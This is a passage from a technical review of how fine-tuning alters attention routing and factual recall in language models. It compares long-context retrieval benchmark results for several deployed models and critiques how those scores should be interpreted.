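The experiment starts with a model that fails and changes only the matrices used to compute its attention scores, so it is good evidence that altered routing caused part of the loss. HypeNet-9B recovered only partly, and there may be other causes. The restored matrices receive vectors from layers that fine-tuning has changed, so they may not reproduce the old queries and keys. The values or the recurrent layers may also have become worse at passing on the evidence. In HypeNet-5B, after the second set of reasoning traces had improved retrieval, restoring the matrices lowered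 accuracy on test 3 from 91.4% to 79.4%.

### Models with softmax attention in every layer

Hybrids might be vulnerable because they have so few softmax layers. To check, the researchers also fine-tuned three ordinary transformers. The table shows accuracy on test 3 at 64,000 tokens:

| Model | Before | After | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6 | 99.4 | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.6 | 90.8 | 93.4 |
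| Mistral-7B | 81.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

Mistral lost more than any of the hybrids, so the damage is not specific to hybrid models. The repair barely helped Mistral. In these models, the repair covered only the quarter of layers that mattered most for retrieval, so the remaining fault could lie in the routing of other layers or outside routing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Mistral was already weaker on long texts. They found that the training signal in Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at long distances instead of continuing to fade, which may explain why that model lost little. Measuring the signal in Mistral would help test this explanation.

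Later training can also improve retrieval, as Ma and Okazaki found when they trained models against versions with masked retrieval heads. In *LoongRL* (2025), reinforcement learning on 16,000-token texts raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's needle accuracy to 100%.

The length of the training texts may matter too. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Long Helps Short*, fine-tuned one copy of a long-context Llama model on short conversations and another on long texts. Largely the same heads retrieved facts in both copies, but the heads' retrieval scores totaled 15.39 after training on short conversations and 16.94 after training on long texts. The long texts may have raised the total rather than the short ones lowering it, and the two datasets also differed in content.

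### When new facts displace old ones

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts it used to recall from its weights, even when the question is short. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using a design from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 about facts it did not know, then tested it on other facts it had known before this training.

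Accuracy on these old facts peaked at 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. The table shows how the outcome depended on which weights the researchers trained.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Old facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
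| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Training the feed-forward layers alone did as much damage as training the whole model, so a model can lose old facts even if its attention matrices do not change. Training attention alone protected the old facts, but the model learned almost nothing new. Larger models kept the old facts only when training was limited to a single kind of attention matrix, such as the one that produces keys.

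The model might have run out of room for facts, or learned to answer whether or not it knew the answer, or the new facts might have interfered with old ones about similar things. To test these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model about invented places, each located in a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. After a million such facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the random labels. This suggests interference, because a lack of room or a habit of guessing should have done similar harm in both cases.

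With 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily as the invented names became more like real ones, from 2.1 points when the average similarity between their internal vectors was 0.45 to 10.3 points when it was 0.71. The researchers explain this by treating the model's facts as one shared memory, in which learning a fact about one name changes the answers for other names in proportion to how similar the names are.

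Suppose that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the logit of "Greece" by 5 for Bergadena. If Milan's vector has a similarity of 0.71 to Bergadena's, the logit of "Greece" also rises by 3.55 for Milan. If "Italy" was ahead by 3, the model now answers "Greece" for Milan. With a similarity of 0.45, the rise is only 2.25, and the model still answers "Italy".

Their remedy is self-distillation. After one pass through the known facts, they save a copy of the model, and for the rest of training they penalise the model when its output probabilities move away from the copy's. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, and its accuracy on old facts ended only about 2 points below its peak. On ordinary instruction data, the method reduced the accuracy loss from 7.4 points to 1.7, though that test had only 229 questions. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well.

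These results concern stored facts more than long-range routing, and they agree with Zucchet and colleagues' earlier finding that training on new biographies mainly damages the feed-forward layers. But Kaplan and colleagues did not measure attention, which can shift when its inputs change even if its matrices do not. They also accept that the model may still hold some of the lost facts in its weights but fail to recall them.

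In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on questions about invented people. When all the training facts of one type, such as what each person had studied, were new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The larger the share of new facts, the less attention the model gave to the person's name.

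To test whether this shift caused the errors, they penalised changes in the attention layers' outputs during training. The model then made fewer errors, including on questions about real people and places. But on those questions, attention to the name fell even further than without the penalty, so reduced attention to names can't fully explain the errors. Attention outputs also depend on what heads extract, so the test does not isolate routing.

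The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on tasks that resembled the training questions in wording but not in meaning, and by 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

Dang and colleagues reduced the errors by saving known facts for the end of training. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and attention to names recovered. Mixing the same facts throughout training helped less. The late examples also reduced errors on types of fact they did not cover, which suggests they repaired a general way of recalling facts rather than individual facts.

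## What tests of deployed models show

Researchers could trace the damage from fine-tuning because they could put a model's old matrices back and see what changed. The companies behind the most widely used models rarely let outsiders do this or even record attention weights, so outsiders usually have to judge these models by their answers alone.

### Scores at up to a million tokens

Developers often test long contexts with MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model is given a long conversation with several similar requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and has to reproduce the reply to one of them, say, the sixth. The hardest common version has eight similar requests. Because the requests are so alike, the model has to tell them apart by their order, as in the interference tests where it had to give a category's latest value.

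| Model | Score at 256,000–512,000 tokens | Score at 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not reported | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Not reported | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 |

The last two rows come from OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and the others from a blog by the software vendor CodingFleet. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, so OpenAI's score on the longest texts rose by about 60 points within the year.

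Newer models are not always better at retrieving facts from long contexts. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 76 at one million tokens, more than twice the score of its successor, Opus 4.7. Later training can damage long-range retrieval, but other changes can too, and the two scores may come from different test settings.

GPT-6 Astra's result is strong evidence that a deployed model can pick out one of several similar items in a very long text, but weaker evidence that attention itself has improved. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so the model may have listed the requests in order before answering. In the counting experiments, this kind of list split one hard lookup into several easier ones. The announcement also does not describe the model's attention layers.

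OpenAI gives no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models. It has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, but a search found no comparable score for the newer model. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has no long-context retrieval test. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists only ProgramBench, a programming test, under "Long context". The scores above also do not cover Gemini 4 or the leading open-weight models.

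Claude Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, has been tested on GraphWalks, which describes a network as a long list of links between random codes. In one task, the model must find the codes that link directly to a given code. In a harder one, it must follow links outward from a starting point. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on the direct links at one million tokens. On the harder task it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million.

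Missed links would compound in the harder task because each step depends on the one before. But a longer list also describes a larger network, so the search may get harder even if the model finds every link it looks for.

### Ten facts in a very long story

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested four cheaper commercial models on Balzac novels condensed to fit each model's maximum length. They added invented facts about the characters so that the models could not answer from their weights. Each 30-question quiz tested whether a model could repeat a fact, draw an inference and recognise when the text held no answer. GPT-5-mini graded the answers and agreed with a human grader on 59 of 60.

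When one paragraph held all the facts, Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated 99% of them correctly in a text of one million tokens, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did the same at 128,000 tokens. GPT-5-mini scored 89% at 272,000 tokens and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 68% at 175,000, so the longest text did not produce the lowest score.

The researchers then scattered ten facts through a full-length text in nine patterns. Each cell shows the percentage of facts the model repeated correctly, first under ordinary instructions and then with an added instruction not to make anything up.

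| Where the facts were | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 90 / 80 | 100 / 70 | 30 / 10 | 100 / 90 |
| Around the middle (normal) | 80 / 90 | 60 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 90 / 90 |
| Tightly around the middle, with a few far away (Lorentzian) | 80 / 80 | 0 / 0 | 50 / 40 | 100 / 100 |
| In two clusters | 90 / 80 | 80 / 80 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 80 |
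| Mostly at the two ends (arcsine) | 80 / 90 | 100 / 70 | 40 / 50 | 90 / 90 |
| Mostly near the start (exponential) | 80 / 80 | 90 / 90 | 60 / 60 | 100 / 90 |
| Mostly near the end (exponential, reversed) | 80 / 70 | 80 / 70 | 60 / 50 | 100 / 70 |
| Skewed towards the start (Rayleigh) | 80 / 80 | 80 / 60 | 10 / 10 | 100 / 90 |
| Skewed towards the end (Rayleigh, reversed) | 70 / 80 | 60 / 0 | 60 / 60 | 100 / 100 |

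GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku each scored zero on some patterns, while Gemini and DeepSeek never fell below 70%. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the failures "distributional collapse" and attribute them to the difficulty of tracking scattered facts. That explanation fits GPT-5-mini poorly, since it repeated all ten facts when they were evenly spread and none when they were tightly clustered. Poor recall from the middle of the text would better explain GPT-5-mini's results, but it doesn't fit Claude Haiku, which repeated half the facts in the tightest central cluster and none in the looser one.

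Each number also comes from a single response to a whole quiz. In the tightly clustered case, GPT-5-mini scored 0% on repeating facts, 0% on inference and 100% on recognising missing information. A model would get these scores by answering "not mentioned" to all thirty questions. The reported probability that the gap between ten right answers and none arose by chance is about 1 in 100,000, but this treats the ten answers as independent. A single decision not to answer could have produced all ten errors. Repeating each pattern with the facts in slightly different places would show whether the collapse is real.

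Ebrahimzadeh and Salili offer dilution as a possible cause. They suggest that DeepSeek may avoid it because its mixture-of-experts design sends each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks. They present the idea as a hypothesis, since the designs of several of the models are secret. A mixture-of-experts design changes the feed-forward layers but not attention, so it would not reduce dilution by itself.

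### Telling a model not to make things up

The added instruction told the models to answer "not mentioned" if the story neither stated nor implied the answer. With all the facts in one paragraph of a full-length text, the instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy on repeating facts from 89% to 72%, but raised its accuracy on recognising missing information from 73% to 90%. The other three models lost at most two points on repeating facts. Across the nine scattered patterns, GPT-5-mini's average fell from 72% to 49%.

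The instruction came after the story and the questions, and no position attends to later ones, so the instruction could not change how the model processed the story. The extra errors arose later, when the model searched the story for an answer, used what it found, or either replied or declined to. The simplest explanation is that the model declined to reply, because the instruction was about whether to reply.

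Comparing the two prompts still leaves the original 11% of errors unexplained. Suppose that a right answer requires the model to find the fact, extract it and be willing to give it, and that the chances of success at each step multiply:

| Finds the fact | Extracts it | Gives the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The first model has a routing problem and the second an extraction problem, but their scores are identical under both prompts.

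### Chroma's test of 18 models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reported an earlier test of 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma has a commercial interest in finding problems, because it sells retrieval software that would be less useful if models could reliably read everything at once. It released its code so that others could check the results. The models are now more than a year old, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to how large they are in current models.

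Chroma wrote eight versions of the evidence for each question, some closer to the question's meaning than others. It then kept each question and version fixed while varying the length of the surrounding text and the position of the evidence, using eight lengths and eleven positions. The better models could use even the less similar versions in short texts, but accuracy fell faster with length for those versions.

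NoLiMa had found a similar decline, but most of its questions also required outside knowledge. Chroma's result suggests that a weak match can cause a decline even when no outside knowledge is needed. This fits dilution, which harms weak matches sooner. The evidence's position in the text made no notable difference, so position encoding is a less likely cause on this task.

Chroma also tested distractors. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with input length. Competition for attention could explain this, but the model may also have attended to the right sentence and then misjudged which one answered the question.

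The models also made different errors when the text contained distractors. Claude models often responded that no answer could be found, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. The same uncertain match inside a model could lead to either response, depending on how its developers had trained it to handle uncertainty.

Filler on the same topic as the evidence did not always make the evidence harder to find. In a collection of essays, models found evidence more easily when its topic was unrelated to the essays, but in a collection of research papers, the difference was minimal.

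### Thousands of drug measurements

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists of invented measurements, such as how strongly compound DRG-0042 binds to target TGT-017, and asked for individual values. The model answered 99–100% of the questions correctly at every list size up to 7,000 facts, or about 195,000 tokens, although Zahn and Chana had expected a long list of similar facts to overwhelm it. Lists of 8,000 and 10,000 facts exceeded the model's maximum context length.

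At 7,000 facts, the model answered all 150 questions correctly over five runs. Its true error rate could still be about 2%, which would matter in a task that chains many lookups.

A harder version of the test used 1,000 facts about combinations of 20 drugs and 50 gene mutations. Many of the facts differed only in the mutation's name and the value, but Claude again made no errors. Zahn and Chana were promoting a rival system that stores facts in an external database, so they had little reason to exaggerate the model's accuracy.

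The result fits the earlier finding that shared sentence patterns do much less harm than contradictions. Each question had one right answer and repeated the exact codes or names from the evidence, which gives attention a strong match even among thousands of similar entries. The result does not show that the model could find the same facts from a description of the drug.

GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret. With 1,000 facts, it scored 93% in one run and 0% in the other four, and with 3,000 it scored 0% in all five. A list of 1,000 facts is about 27,000 tokens, so to explain these scores, dilution would have to be severe at that length and vary greatly between runs. Zahn and Chana suggest that a refusal or a technical limit may be the cause.

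Combining two facts was much harder than finding one. The researchers gave the model 500 facts and asked 19 questions, such as how strong a drug is when the drug is identified by the two proteins it blocks. The model answered 6 correctly. When their database supplied only the relevant facts, the model answered 15 correctly, which suggests that it had trouble picking those facts out of the full list. But the database system also split each question into steps, which could have helped even if the model had already attended to the right facts.

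### Facts repeated at every turn

*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) found no forgetting in very long conversations. Ma and Liu gave each model 12 facts at the start, such as a project's code name. In every later message, they included 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or misleading text and asked for a summary of the session or an answer that depended on the facts. GPT-4o kept all 12 facts for at least 140 turns, and the researchers stopped at 142 for lack of time. A DeepSeek model kept all 12 for 200 turns.

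The task became easier over time because the models often restated the facts in their summaries. By turn 140, a model could copy the facts from a recent reply without attending to the first message. Serval's model kept its running count accurate in much the same way.

Repetition also counteracts dilution. In the earlier example with 100,000 positions and a margin of 8, a fact stated once receives 0.03 of the attention, but 140 copies with the same margin would receive 0.81 in total. The copies may also have made GPT-4o less likely to accept contradictions. When a user tried to change the code name from AlphaStarFish to BetaFish, its reply cited the original name and requested clarification.

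Ma and Liu acknowledge that the repeated facts made the test easy. The test shows that a model can still recall facts late in a long conversation if it keeps using them. A fact mentioned once and needed 140 turns later would better test retrieval over a distance.

### Notes, searches and summaries

Many products no longer rely on attention alone to remember a long session. They may replace the older part of a conversation with a summary when it approaches the maximum length. Zahn and Chana tested how this affected a model's recall of 20 unusual decisions from an 88-turn conversation, such as retrying a failed operation seven times instead of the usual three. With the full conversation in its context, the model recalled all 20. It recalled an average of 91% after one round of summarising, 62% after two and 46% after three.

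If the summary of earlier text leaves out a decision, no attention head can find it, and the model may make the usual choice instead without any sign that something is missing. To a user, this looks the same as a failure of attention.

Other features also do some of the retrieval. In its programming tool Codex, OpenAI lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search parts of the session that no longer fit in the context. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens in long tasks and uses its own notes to improve its work. Its context is limited to one million tokens by default, so it cannot attend to an entire task of that length at once. Success on these tasks reflects the notes and search tools as well as attention, so a test of attention alone would have to turn those features off.
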